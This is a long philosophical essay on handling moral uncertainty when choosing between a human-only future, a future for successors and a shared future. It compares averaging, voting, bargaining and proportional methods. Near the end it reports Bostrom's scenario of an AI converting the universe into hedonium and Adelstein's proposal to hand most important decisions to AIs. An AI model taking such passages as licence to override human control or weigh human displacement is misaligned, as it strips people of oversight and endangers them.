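A threshold rule runs into trouble when risks are combined. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) gives an example in which two skiers are each about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. You may kill a skier who is doing this deliberately, but never one who is oblivious. Suppose each skier has an independent 4% chance of being oblivious. If the rule permits a shot when that chance is below 5%, you may shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one is oblivious is 7.84%, so it seems that you may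 not shoot both. If one bullet could kill them both, the rule would apparently forbid that shot while allowing two separate ones.

Ben's moral doubt stays the same however many displacements there are, because if displacing people is absolutely wrong, every displacement is wrong. Factual doubts, however, do build up. Suppose a government buys out a hundred human communities to make room for successors, and each purchase has an independent 1% chance that the residents signed under duress. The risk for each purchase is below the 5% threshold, but there is a 63% chance that at least one is a forced displacement.

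In a reply reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch apply the threshold to each person's risk of being wronged instead of the total risk. That would allow all hundred purchases. Michael Huemer objects that it would also favor exposing a great many people to a risk just below the threshold over exposing one person to a risk just above it, even though someone in the larger group would almost certainly be harmed.

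Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* gives a reason for putting the threshold in a particular place. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. Choosing the dominated option seems hard to justify. Suppose that keeping an absolute duty ranks above every other outcome, breaking one ranks below every other outcome, and Ben is 50% confident in the prohibition.

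| Ben's choice | Prohibition true (50%) | Prohibition false (50%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave people in place | Best possible | 0 |
| Displace them | Worst possible | 100 |

Both options have a 50% chance of reaching at least 100. Leaving people in place is certain to reach at least 0, while displacing them has only a 50% chance of doing so. Only leaving them in place can achieve the best possible result, so that option dominates. If Ben's credence in the prohibition falls to 49%, displacement has a 51% chance of reaching 100 and is no longer dominated. The credence needed for dominance is lower if he also doubts the benefits of displacement. It drops to 40% if there is a one-in-three chance that displacing people would turn out worse than leaving them in place even if the prohibition is false.

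This argument needs no exchange rate, but it assumes that keeping the duty ranks above any benefit to successors, which someone who accepts species neutrality could deny. The threshold also seems far too high for serious wrongs, since a judge shouldn't punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts that other principles might require more caution, so the argument sets only a minimum level of caution.

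When risks combine, Tarsney would have the government assess each purchase separately as long as it could have left out any of them, even if one signature completed them all. If it had to buy out all hundred communities or none, it would face a single choice with a 63% risk. Whether it may displace them all could therefore depend on whether it could spare one. Tarsney admits that this kind of result is very counterintuitive, but argues that absolutists have to draw an odd line somewhere. Most people would accept a 1% risk of killing one innocent person to save ten others. A thousand such risks would save 10,000 people and kill about ten. A series of small steps, each hard to reject, leads from there to killing ten innocent people whose names we know.

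### Views that only rank the futures

MacAskill and colleagues also suggest treating absolutism as a view that ranks options without measuring how much better one is than another. For such views, they recommend a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's score on a view is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. We multiply each score by our credence in the view and add up the results for each option.

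If both of Ben's views only rank the three futures, the scores are as follows.

| Future | Human-centered score | Species-neutral score | Weighted total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humans only | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 |
| Shared | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Successors only | −2 | 2 | 2 − 4p |

The humans-only future wins if p is above 0.5, the successors-only future wins if p is below 0.5, and all three futures tie at exactly 0.5, so sharing never wins outright. My Favorite Theory gives the same recommendations, except that it doesn't settle what to do at 0.5. MacAskill and colleagues recognize that someone might prefer the middle option in a tie like this, but they regard that as a kind of risk aversion, which their default method leaves out.

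The result changes if Ben finds a third view credible, on which humanity must survive but successors should have everything else. This view ranks sharing first, the humans-only option second and the successors-only option last. If Ben has 25% credence in it, 40% in the species-neutral view and 35% in the view that ranks humans-only first, sharing scores 0.5, humans-only −0.1 and successors-only −0.4. He therefore shares, although only the view he finds least likely ranks sharing first. If he had equal credence in the other two views, even 1% credence in this one would be enough to make him share.

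More realistically, the species-neutral view assigns amounts of value and the human-centered view only ranks the futures. MacAskill and colleagues would then treat the Borda scores as amounts and give both views the same variance. Sharing wins if p is between about 0.02% and 63%, compared with an upper limit of 90.5% when the human-centered view rated sharing at 90. A Borda score puts sharing exactly halfway between the best and worst futures, so Ben has less reason to share when the human-centered view provides only a ranking.

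Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda rule seems to turn rankings into amounts. *Vive la Différence?* argues that infinitely many sets of numbers fit any ranking, and that a view that only ranks options gives no reason to prefer one set. Equal steps between ranks may be the most natural choice, but they make the result depend on options that nobody would choose. For example, when both views only rank, adding a second humans-only future that is slightly worse than the original on both views lowers the credence at which the original wins from 50% to 40%, because the original now has one more option below it on each view.

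Discarding the amounts would treat every view alike, but Tarsney thinks this has serious drawbacks too. If Ben kept only the species-neutral ranking, he would ignore that sharing is only a hundredth of a point worse on that view. The losses can also accumulate. Tarsney imagines three equally likely theories and three choices. In each choice, one option is worth 1 point on two of the theories and nothing on the third, while the other option is worth 10 points on the third and nothing on the other two. The third theory is a different one each time. Always choosing the option that two theories favor gives each theory a total of 2 points, while always choosing the other option gives each theory 10.

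Tarsney tentatively prefers a two-stage method. Ben would first average the views that have comparable amounts, then treat the result as a single view and weigh it against the others by credence. Say he gives 3/9 of his credence to the species-neutral view, 2/9 to a human-centered view with amounts, and 4/9 to a prohibition on taking anything from humans. If K is 1, the average of the first two views favors sharing. Those views together have 5/9 of his credence, so he shares.

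Now suppose Ben gives up the human-centered view with amounts, and his other credences rise in proportion. The prohibition now has a credence of 4/7 and the species-neutral view 3/7, so he gives everything to humans. He has switched to that option because he lost confidence in a view that ranked it first. MacAskill raised this kind of objection to methods with several stages. Tarsney replies that the rival methods have the same defect once we include factual uncertainty. That is a fair reply to defenders of those methods, but it doesn't solve Ben's problem.

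### Three routes to a future without humans

A prohibition applies to what people do, so Ben can't apply it until he knows how the successors-only future would come about. He could describe his options more fully, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an outcome can include the act that produces it. Consider three routes to the same population of happy successors:

- Someone kills the remaining humans.
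- Everyone freely decides not to have children, as in Shiller's gentle extinction.
- Over several generations, people agree to hand their companies, land and public offices to successors who can run them better, until the last humans have no influence and leave no descendants.

The four human-centered claims give different verdicts on these routes.

| Claim | Killing | No children | Gradual handover |
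|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity has final value | Against | Against | Against |
| Humans may favor their own kind | Against | Often against | Often against |
| Nobody may displace existing people | Against | No objection | Against if consent fails |
| Existing people take priority | Against | No objection if they are content | Against if they end up worse off |

The gradual handover is the hardest to judge. The people who sign away an office or a farm may consent freely, but their grandchildren will inherit a world in which humans control nothing, without ever having had the chance to refuse. Anyone who accepts the constraint against displacement has to decide whether one generation can consent for the next. Giving priority to existing people doesn't avoid the problem, because the grandchildren will eventually be existing people.

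The route could change Ben's decision. Suppose that sharing is impossible and K is 1. Ben assigns a credence of 0.4 to the species-neutral view, 0.2 to humanity's final value, 0.2 to the constraint, 0.1 to partiality and 0.1 to priority for existing people. For simplicity, each claim that counts against a route makes humans only 100 points better than that route, and the others rate the two equally.

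All four human-centered claims count against killing, so the humans-only future gains 60 points and loses 40, and Ben chooses it. If everyone freely decides not to have children, only final value and partiality count against the successors-only future. The humans-only future then gains 30 points and loses 40, and Ben should accept the end of humanity. The gradual handover gives the same result if the consent is genuine. If it isn't, the constraint adds at least 20 points, and Ben should choose the humans-only future. When Ben can share, he should do so in all these cases, so with K at 1 the route matters only if he can't share.

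These figures probably understate the case against killing. A rule against killing some people to make room for happier ones can be species-neutral, and it would also protect successors from humans. Some of Ben's credence in species-neutral views may therefore belong to views that also forbid killing.

Constraints also depend on who is acting. Many people who accept a constraint against killing think you shouldn't kill one person even to stop others from killing several. On this view, Ben has a stronger reason not to displace people himself than to prevent someone else from doing it. If he is a funder deciding whether to oppose another group's plan, the constraint may give him less guidance than humanity's final value, which is lost no matter who is responsible.

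### Partiality as a reason for choosing

A father has a reason to save his own child instead of a stranger's, and the stranger doesn't share that reason. The father doesn't have to believe that the universe is better with his child in it. Choiceworthiness can include reasons like this, so Ben can give the humans-only future extra points because he is human. He doesn't have to claim that human happiness is a better kind of happiness.

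Ben has to claim that loyalty gives him a positive reason to choose the humans, not just permission to do so. If humans are merely allowed to favor their own kind, both the humans-only and the successors-only futures may be permissible, and on one way of scoring permissible options they are equally choiceworthy. Partiality then wouldn't affect how their averages compare.

If the same resources could support 120 times as many successors as humans, with lives as good as ours, even someone who gives a human life ten times the weight of a successor's out of loyalty should prefer the successors-only future. The weight would have to be above 120 to favor the humans-only future. Suppose Ben is unsure whether the right weight is 1 or 1,000. Loving your own child doesn't make other children matter less, so it seems natural to hold the value of a successor's life fixed and let loyalty add to the value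 of a human's. Ben should then prefer the humans-only future if his credence in the higher weight is above about 12%. If he instead held the value of a human life fixed, he would need a credence of more than 99%.

A successor who accepted the same theory of partiality would give the extra weight to successors. It could agree with Ben about every fact and about how good each future would be for the universe, and still have reason to choose differently.

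## Bargaining and voting between the two views

Instead of averaging, Ben could choose the future that supporters of the two views would agree on if they had to bargain. A buyer and a seller can agree on the price of a house without working out which of them will be happier with the sale. If the two views' supporters can do the same, Ben doesn't need K.

### The moral parliament

The idea of a moral parliament first appeared in Bostrom's blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), which describes joint work with Toby Ord. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and she does what the parliament decides. Bostrom's example is someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates would give way on most issues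 to win the one they care about most, so the person might donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

In an ordinary parliament, 51 delegates who voted together could ignore the other 49. To prevent this, Bostrom and Ord suppose that the delegates believe each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, even though the option with the most votes always wins.

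Bostrom described the parliament as "a kind of metaphor" and admitted that it was under-determined. The post doesn't explain which deal the delegates would make if several would benefit everyone, who decides what they vote on, or whether they meet once or for every decision. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* later invited readers of the forum LessWrong to work out a formal version together.

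Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, supply some of the missing rules. The delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes on different motions or propose new options. Each delegate then votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting.

Suppose p is 0.5, so Ben's parliament has 50 delegates for each view. If they all vote for their favorite future, humans only and successors only each have a 50% chance of winning, so each side gets an expected 50 points on its own scale. If they all vote for sharing, the human-centered delegates get 90 points and the species-neutral delegates get 99.99.

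Even a large majority has reason to bargain. At p = 0.95, the 95 human-centered delegates expect 95 points without a deal, because there is a 5% chance of a future without humans. They won't all vote for sharing, which would give them only 90, but two of them could offer to do so if the five species-neutral delegates do the same. That would leave 93 votes for humans only and 7 for sharing, which raises the human-centered side's expected points from 95 to 99.3 and the species-neutral side's from 5 to about 7.

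Newberry and Ord follow the 2009 proposal in having delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, while Ben actually does whatever gets the most votes. They worry that a real lottery might select an option that almost everyone rejects. Avoiding that risk seems sensible, but the five species-neutral delegates then get nothing for their votes, because Ben gives everything to humans instead of taking the 7% chance of sharing they bargained for.

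The parliament avoids one of the problems with My Favorite Theory. If Ben divides his species-neutral credence between two theories that agree about the choice, the same number of delegates still vote the same way.

Newberry and Ord also claim that a parliament can find compromises that averaging misses. Suppose sharing scored only 40 on each of Ben's scales. Averaging could never recommend it, because one of the extremes has a higher average whatever the values of p and K. Newberry and Ord think a parliament might choose such an option if each extreme is barely tolerable on one of the views. But each side would consider sharing no better than a 40% chance of getting its own way, so with 50 delegates each, both would prefer the lottery.

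Their main example shows that the rules still leave much to judgment. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, including clams, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. The pie is best on the view she finds most likely, and the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. That seems plausible, but they don't calculate what the delegates who prefer linguine would accept in return for giving it up.

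Voting also brings a problem of its own, known as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose Ben divides his credence equally among three views:

| Rank | View A | View B | View C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Humans only | Shared | Successors only |
| Middle | Shared | Successors only | Humans only |
| Worst | Successors only | Humans only | Shared |

Someone might hold view C because she thinks living as a tiny minority in a world run by others would be degrading, and humanity should either keep the future for itself or leave it to its successors. If Ben's delegates vote on two futures at a time without making deals, two thirds choose humans only over sharing, two thirds choose sharing over successors only, and two thirds choose successors only over humans only. Ben's choice between any two futures is clear, but his choices don't form a single ranking. Newberry and Ord regard this as a major defect,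 though they think avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting it.

### The Nash bargaining model

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use bargaining without voting. They apply John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, adjusted to give more credible views more influence.

The model needs a score for every option on each view, the person's credences, and a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if there is no deal. The options include lotteries, such as a 30% chance of sharing and a 70% chance of humans only. The scores must also reflect how each view ranks lotteries, as Ben's already do. Write h(A) and s(A) for the human-centered and species-neutral scores of an option A, and d₁ and d₂ for the two sides' scores at the disagreement point. Of the options that leave neither side worse off than disagreement, Ben should choose the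 one with the largest value of

(h(A) − d₁)ᵖ × (s(A) − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ.

Each bracket is one side's gain from the deal, and the exponents give the more credible view more influence. Because the formula multiplies the gains, it favors options that give something to both sides. With equal credences, gains of 4 and 4 rank above gains of 2 and 6, because 4 × 4 is 16 and 2 × 6 is 12, even though both pairs add up to 8.

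The choice does not depend on an exchange rate between the two views. If Ben multiplies every species-neutral score by 1,000, this multiplies the result for every option by the same number, so the same option still ranks first. Dividing a view into identical copies doesn't change the choice either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

Ben still has to choose a disagreement point. One candidate is the random-dictator point, a lottery in which each view gets its first choice with a probability equal to Ben's credence in that view. In the three-futures case, the lottery gives the human-centered side 100p points and the species-neutral side 100(1 − p).

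At p = 0.5, each side expects 50 points if there is no deal. Sharing gains the human-centered side 90 − 50 = 40 points and the species-neutral side 99.99 − 50 = 49.99. The result is

40⁰·⁵ × 49.99⁰·⁵ ≈ 44.7,

and no lottery among the three futures does better, so Ben shares.

At p = 0.95, the human-centered side expects 95 points without a deal and turns down sharing. But a lottery can benefit both sides. If q is the chance of sharing and the rest of the probability goes to humans only, the gains are 5 − 10q for the human-centered side and 99.99q − 5 for the species-neutral side. The formula then becomes

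(5 − 10q)⁰·⁹⁵ × (99.99q − 5)⁰·⁰⁵,

which is largest when q is about 0.07. Ben should therefore accept a 93% chance of humans only and a 7% chance of sharing, almost exactly the deal that the delegates reached by trading votes. Although he still has 5% credence in the species-neutral view, the successors-only future has no chance at all, because both sides do better by replacing it with sharing.

With this disagreement point, Ben shares for certain if p is between about 1% and 72%. Above that range he has to use a lottery between sharing and humans only, and below it a lottery between sharing and successors only.

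### Where the bargaining starts

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't settle on a disagreement point. When people bargain, there is usually some fact about what will happen if they fail to agree. Moral views don't really negotiate, so Ben has no such fact to discover and has to pick a point that gives sensible results in the model.

Another candidate they consider is the worst available score on each view, which they call the anti-utopia point. This is 0 on both of Ben's scales, though no single future scores 0 on both.

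| Credence in the human-centered view (p) | Chance of sharing, random-dictator point | Chance of sharing, anti-utopia point |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 1% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 10% |

The remaining probability in the random-dictator column goes to "successors only" in the top row and to "humans only" in every other row. The choice of starting point makes no difference at intermediate credences, but at p = 0.9 it determines whether the chance of sharing is 19% or 100%.

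A third possibility is that without a deal, Ben does nothing. If that would leave everything to humans, the human-centered side already has the full 100 points and can't gain from any agreement. Humans would still get everything even if Ben were 99% confident in the species-neutral view. If doing nothing would leave everything to successors, the species-neutral side could block any deal in the same way. Under this assumption, bargaining would mostly preserve whatever was going to happen anyway.

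The starting point can also bring back a kind of fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a view with very little credence can win outright if disagreement would be catastrophic by the rival view's standards but hardly matter by its own. Suppose sharing is impossible, p is only 0.01, and vast numbers of successors will suffer if there is no deal. That suffering scores −10,000 on the species-neutral scale and 0 on the human-centered scale. From a starting point of −10,000, the species-neutral side gains 10,100 from successors only and 10,000 from humans only. It gives up very little by conceding, so the bargain results in the humans-only future.

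Adding a terrible option can shift the anti-utopia point in the same way. If we add to Ben's three futures a future of miserable successors, scored −100 on the species-neutral scale and 0 on the human-centered scale, the highest p at which he shares for certain falls from 90% to about 82%. Nobody would choose this future, since the successors-only future is better on one view and no worse on the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving such options out when setting the disagreement point. They note that the same remedy is available for variance normalization, which behaves much like bargaining in many cases.

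A further difficulty is that when sharing is impossible, the random-dictator and anti-utopia points both lead to a lottery in which humans get everything with probability p. At p = 0.5, Ben would toss a coin to decide whether humanity continues. He could instead follow Newberry and Ord and choose the more likely result, but he would make the same choice under My Favorite Theory.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a milder case in which James wants to divide a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare because he doesn't know which matters more. The Nash formula can justify dividing the budget even if every extra dollar does as much good as the last. But it treats dividing as no better than using a weighted coin to choose one charity for the whole sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be just as happy with the coin. If those people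 are right to prefer dividing, the formula's justification for it is the wrong one.

Their 2019 draft tentatively concludes that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. According to *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025), the published version concludes that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor "clearly inferior".

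### Splitting resources in proportion to credence

A simpler compromise gives each view control of a share of one's resources equal to one's credence in it. If Jane is 60% confident that she should fund deworming pills and 40% confident that she should fund local soup kitchens, she gives 60% of her money to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this Proportionality and point out that some philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly this way.

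Averaging rarely supports a proportional split. Suppose that each of Jane's theories considers its favored charity five times as good per dollar as the other. If she gives d% of her money to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness of her giving is 260 + 0.8d, so she should give everything to deworming. A proportional split would be best only if the benefits of extra money diminished at just the right rate.

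Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, considers whether the preference for splitting is just a bias. People who are unsure about ordinary facts divide their savings in strange ways. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their money in bonds, while those offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four fifths in stocks. Lloyd finds that the appeal of splitting survives reflection much better when the uncertainty is moral. But this is an intuition, and someone who doesn't share it has little reason to give up her own way of choosing.

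The Nash formula supports proportional splitting only in special cases. Suppose a donor is 60% confident in global health and 40% confident in helping future generations. If every dollar adds the same value on each view, both the random-dictator and the anti-utopia points lead to a 60–40 split. But if value on the health view rises with the square root of the amount given, so that the first dollars matter most, health's share falls to about 50% with the random-dictator point. On that view, the risk of getting nothing in a lottery now counts for more, so a smaller guaranteed share is acceptable.

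The same thing happens to humanity in Ben's case, on a much larger scale. The human-centered side is so averse to risking the first 0.01% of resources in a lottery that it gives up the other 99.99% to secure them. At p = 0.5, this would be the result even if Ben could divide resources in any proportion.

Kaczmarek and colleagues' Moral Marketplace Theory uses a different starting point for bargaining. Each moral view has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in that view, and who can spend it or make contracts with the others. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, and Lloyd had each proposed something similar. If the representatives can't agree, each spends its own share, so neither risks losing everything.

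Suppose Ben can divide the resources however he likes. At p = 0.5, each representative owns half. If the human-centered score rises steadily from 90 to 100 as the human share of resources grows from 0.01% to 100%, the two proposals lead to very different outcomes.

| Result at p = 0.5 | Humans' share | Human-centered score | Species-neutral score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bargaining from a lottery | 0.01% | 90 | 99.99 |
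| Bargaining from ownership | 50% | 95 | 50 |

The human-centered representative won't give up its half, because going from 95 to 90 is a loss and the species-neutral representative has nothing to offer in return. So Ben's two imaginary negotiations use the same views and credences, but humans get 5,000 times as much in one as in the other.

It isn't obvious which starting point is fairer. Ownership protects humanity without making its survival depend on bargaining. But it leaves half of the species-neutral value unrealized for the sake of 5 points on the human-centered scale, and most people unsure between the views would probably find that wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues appeal to the way property works in markets, which explains where their starting point comes from but not why a 50% chance that a view is true should entitle it to 50% of the universe.

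Their theory departs from proportional splitting when all the representatives can gain from a contract. In one example, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which tells her to fund fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which tells her to fund contraception. If she divides her money, the two programs cancel out. Both views see some value in malaria nets, though neither ranks them first. With f, c and m as the shares of money going to fertility, contraception and malaria, the two scores are

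10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

An even split between fertility and contraception gives each side 0, while spending everything on nets gives each side 3, so the representatives agree on the nets. By the same reasoning, if Ben were about to spend half his money lobbying for human control of space and half lobbying against it, he should look for something both sides consider worthwhile.

The theory needs an addition for indivisible choices. Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the person's credence in that view, and allow contracts before the draw, so bargaining again starts from the random-dictator point. However, they use Nash's original formula, which has no exponents, so credence affects only each ticket's chance of winning. If Ben has only the three futures to choose from, he still shares at p = 0.5. At p = 0.95, his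 chance of sharing is about 27%, compared with 7% in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version.

Without a contract, the winning lottery ticket determines what the person does. Someone with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two people would have a 10% chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this result, which one finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive". They suggest that people who dislike the gamble could do whatever the lottery makes most likely.

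### Bargaining over choices one at a time or together

The most serious problem for all these methods is that the result can depend on how many decisions they cover at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving $1 million to homeless people and giving it to reduce the risk of human extinction. She finds total utilitarianism and common-sense morality equally plausible. Utilitarianism slightly favors killing the one person, but where the money goes matters much more. Common-sense morality slightly favors helping the homeless, but not killing matters much more.

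| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the two sides bargain over each decision separately, neither has anything to offer, so Jenny tosses a coin for each. The expected score is 0 on both views. If they bargain over both decisions together, each side concedes the issue it cares less about. Jenny lets the two people die and reduces extinction risk, which scores 9 on both views.

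The shared future is a package of the same kind. Ben can think of it as two decisions: who gets the first 0.01% of resources, and who gets the rest. The first 0.01% is worth 90 points on the human-centered scale and 0.01 on the species-neutral scale. The rest is worth 10 points on the human-centered scale and 99.99 on the species-neutral scale.

If the two sides settle these questions separately at p = 0.5, each becomes a coin toss, and both sides expect 50 points. If they settle them together, the human-centered side keeps the first 0.01% and the species-neutral side gets the rest, for scores of 90 and 99.99. So bargaining favors sharing only if Ben has the two sides bargain over the whole future at once. If he used majority voting at p = 0.51, with no deals across the two decisions, the human-centered delegates would win both and humans would get everything.

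Averaging avoids this problem as long as the exchange rate stays fixed and the two decisions don't affect each other's value. Ben will then make the same choices whether he averages the scores for the first 0.01% and for the rest separately or averages the scores for whole packages.

Newberry and Ord point out that if Ben combined all his decisions, he would have to convene the parliament once to plan his entire life, which is impossibly complicated. But if the parliament meets too often, he may make a series of choices that is worse on every view than another series he could have chosen. They recommend using common sense about which decisions to combine, but admit that narrower decisions leave less room for compromise.

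Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a more definite rule, bargaining over all the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both of her choices together, so she should. Nobody can decide now on everything she will do for the rest of her life, so the negotiation stays manageable. They add that averaging has a similar problem when it relies on normalization to set the exchange rate.

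This rule would let Ben share, since he can consider both parts of the future at once. But it makes the right choice depend on how far ahead he can plan. Suppose Ben runs a small fund and can decide only this year's grants, while a government planning to settle space can make decisions for a whole century. With the same credences, they might reach opposite conclusions about the same grant, because the government could offer the losing side something later. Ben could also gain options by learning to plan further ahead, and there is no clear point where he should stop.

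### Trading influence between universes

Delegates who can bargain over everything might make deals that depend on facts they don't yet know. The computer engineer Wei Dai described an unsettling example in 2014.

Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. Neither knows how much computation the universe can support. There is a 50% chance that the limit is about 10¹²⁰ operations, and a 50% chance that it is at least 3^^^3, which is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s. Dai chose the odds and the larger number only for illustration.

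Tom and Eve make a bet. If the universe is the smaller one, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it is the larger one, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Eve is happy because the odds are heavily in her favor. Tom is happy because so much more is at stake for him in the larger universe that an extra $100,000 there is worth more than everything he has in the smaller one.

Dai then applied this to the moral parliament. The result is a version of the argument that Moorhouse and MacAskill mention against letting unbounded views have much influence in our world. According to Dai, the best current guess in cosmology is that our universe can support only about 10¹²⁰ operations. If the delegates who care about vast numbers of lives had traded away their votes in small universes before anyone knew that, they would now have almost no influence.

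Ben's species-neutral delegates would be in the same position as Tom. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be small or vast, and that on the species-neutral view, the difference in value between having only humans and having only successors is a million times larger in the vast universe. The human-centered delegates care equally about both universes, because they most value a human community that doesn't need much room.

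If sharing is impossible and p is 0.5, a coin toss would settle each universe separately. Both sides would prefer a deal in which humans get the small universe for certain and have a 1% chance of getting the vast one. The human-centered side would then average 50.5 points instead of 50. The species-neutral side would raise its chance of getting the vast universe, the only one that matters much to it, from 50% to 99%.

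The human-centered and species-neutral delegates can both gain from a trade even if sharing is possible in both universes. The human-centered delegates could ask for the whole small universe, which would raise their score there from 90 to 100, and in return accept a small chance that successors get the vast universe without any humans. They would benefit if that chance was below about 11%. The species-neutral delegates would benefit if it was above about 1%, because a ten-thousandth of the vast universe is worth 100 times as much to them as the entire small one.

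If Ben then found that he lived in the small universe, he would have to give everything to humans. Had the same delegates negotiated about the small universe alone, they would have agreed to share it. The species-neutral view would lose its influence because it values large numbers so highly, which is also why it had so much influence when Ben averaged.

The same reasoning could apply to how much power Ben has. Imagine 99 people who each control 1 unit of resources and one person who controls 901, with Ben equally likely to be any of them. Suppose the human-centered side cares mainly that Ben himself doesn't displace anyone, while the species-neutral side cares about the total resources that go to successors. If the human-centered side controlled Ben when he was one of the 99, and the species-neutral side controlled him when he was the powerful one, the human-centered side would get 99% of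 what it wanted and the species-neutral side would get 90%, compared with 50% each if they tossed a coin in every case. But under this arrangement, the person most able to displace humanity would be the one who didn't have to worry about whether doing so was wrong.

An obvious objection is that nobody made these deals. Tom owes Eve his money because he accepted the bet, but Ben's delegates never met before he learned about cosmology, so there is no promise to bind him. Dai recognized this but was still concerned about losing the potential value in our universe. A defender of the trade could appeal to updateless decision theory, which recommends following the plan one would have chosen before learning one's situation. On that theory, Ben should act as if he had made a deal if he would have chosen that policy in advance. But the theory is controversial, and it is unclear how to apply it to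 people, who never knew their moral credences without also knowing something about the world.

Ben also might not have kept his side of the bargain. If he had discovered that the universe was vast, he would have had to act almost entirely on the species-neutral view, even if that meant letting humanity end. Many people couldn't bring themselves to do that. If Ben couldn't either, the species-neutral delegates would have been foolish to concede the small-universe case in exchange for his promise.

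If Ben averages the two views using a fixed exchange rate for each good life, he gives the species-neutral view less influence in a universe where fewer successors could exist, without needing a hypothetical deal. Unlike such a deal, averaging depends only on what is at stake in the universe he lives in, so a future with 10³⁸ successors still matters enormously even if some other universe could have held more.

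But if the delegates never bargain across possible worlds, Ben may follow a policy that both views rank below another one. This was the objection to My Favorite Theory when he expected a new moral argument, and the reason for letting the two sides discuss several decisions together. Someone who accepts trades in those cases needs to explain why a trade that depends on the size of the universe is different.

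The complaint about unmade promises doesn't apply to deals that Ben could make now. He might think there is a 1% chance that physicists will discover that the accessible universe is vast after all. His delegates could agree today that he will favor successors if they do and humans otherwise. With the earlier numbers, both sides would still gain, although the species-neutral side would gain very little unless the vast universe was more than a million times as valuable.

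*Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai's 2018 follow-up, concedes that a total utilitarian may reject the argument and suggests that she could look for value beyond our universe instead. For example, if we live in a simulation run by a much larger civilization, our descendants might find a way to influence the universe outside it. The species-neutral delegates would then have a great deal at stake here too, and would no longer want to trade away their votes for so little.

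## Dividing resources between humans and successors

Sharing has done well under most of the methods so far, but Ben has considered only one division, in which humans get 0.01% of resources. If he could choose any division, he would have to decide how much humans should get and where, and judge whether they could expect to keep it.

### A region for humans

Bostrom suggests one division in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI that does whatever is morally right, and supposes that the right thing is to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Running human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom would rather set aside the Milky Way for humans and animals, which would still leave a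 hundred billion galaxies for hedonium. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) quotes this passage and disputes it.

Bostrom's example assumes that maximizing pleasure is right and asks how much of our own good we should give up for it, so his proposal isn't a hedge against moral uncertainty. Ben has an additional reason to like the proposal because he doubts that pleasure is all that matters. He might also notice how small a share it sets aside. Bostrom asks for one galaxy, whereas 0.01% of the hundred billion galaxies in the three-futures case would be ten million.

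The blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), makes a similar proposal in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Adelstein wants AIs that reason carefully about ethics to make most important decisions, and proposes a division of space for people who fear they would dislike the results. Current human values would govern the solar system and perhaps a larger region around it, and the AIs would use distant space to produce as much value as possible. Common-sense morality is mostly about what happens on and around Earth. Distant resources would also take so long to reach that people who care less about the far future have little reason to want them.

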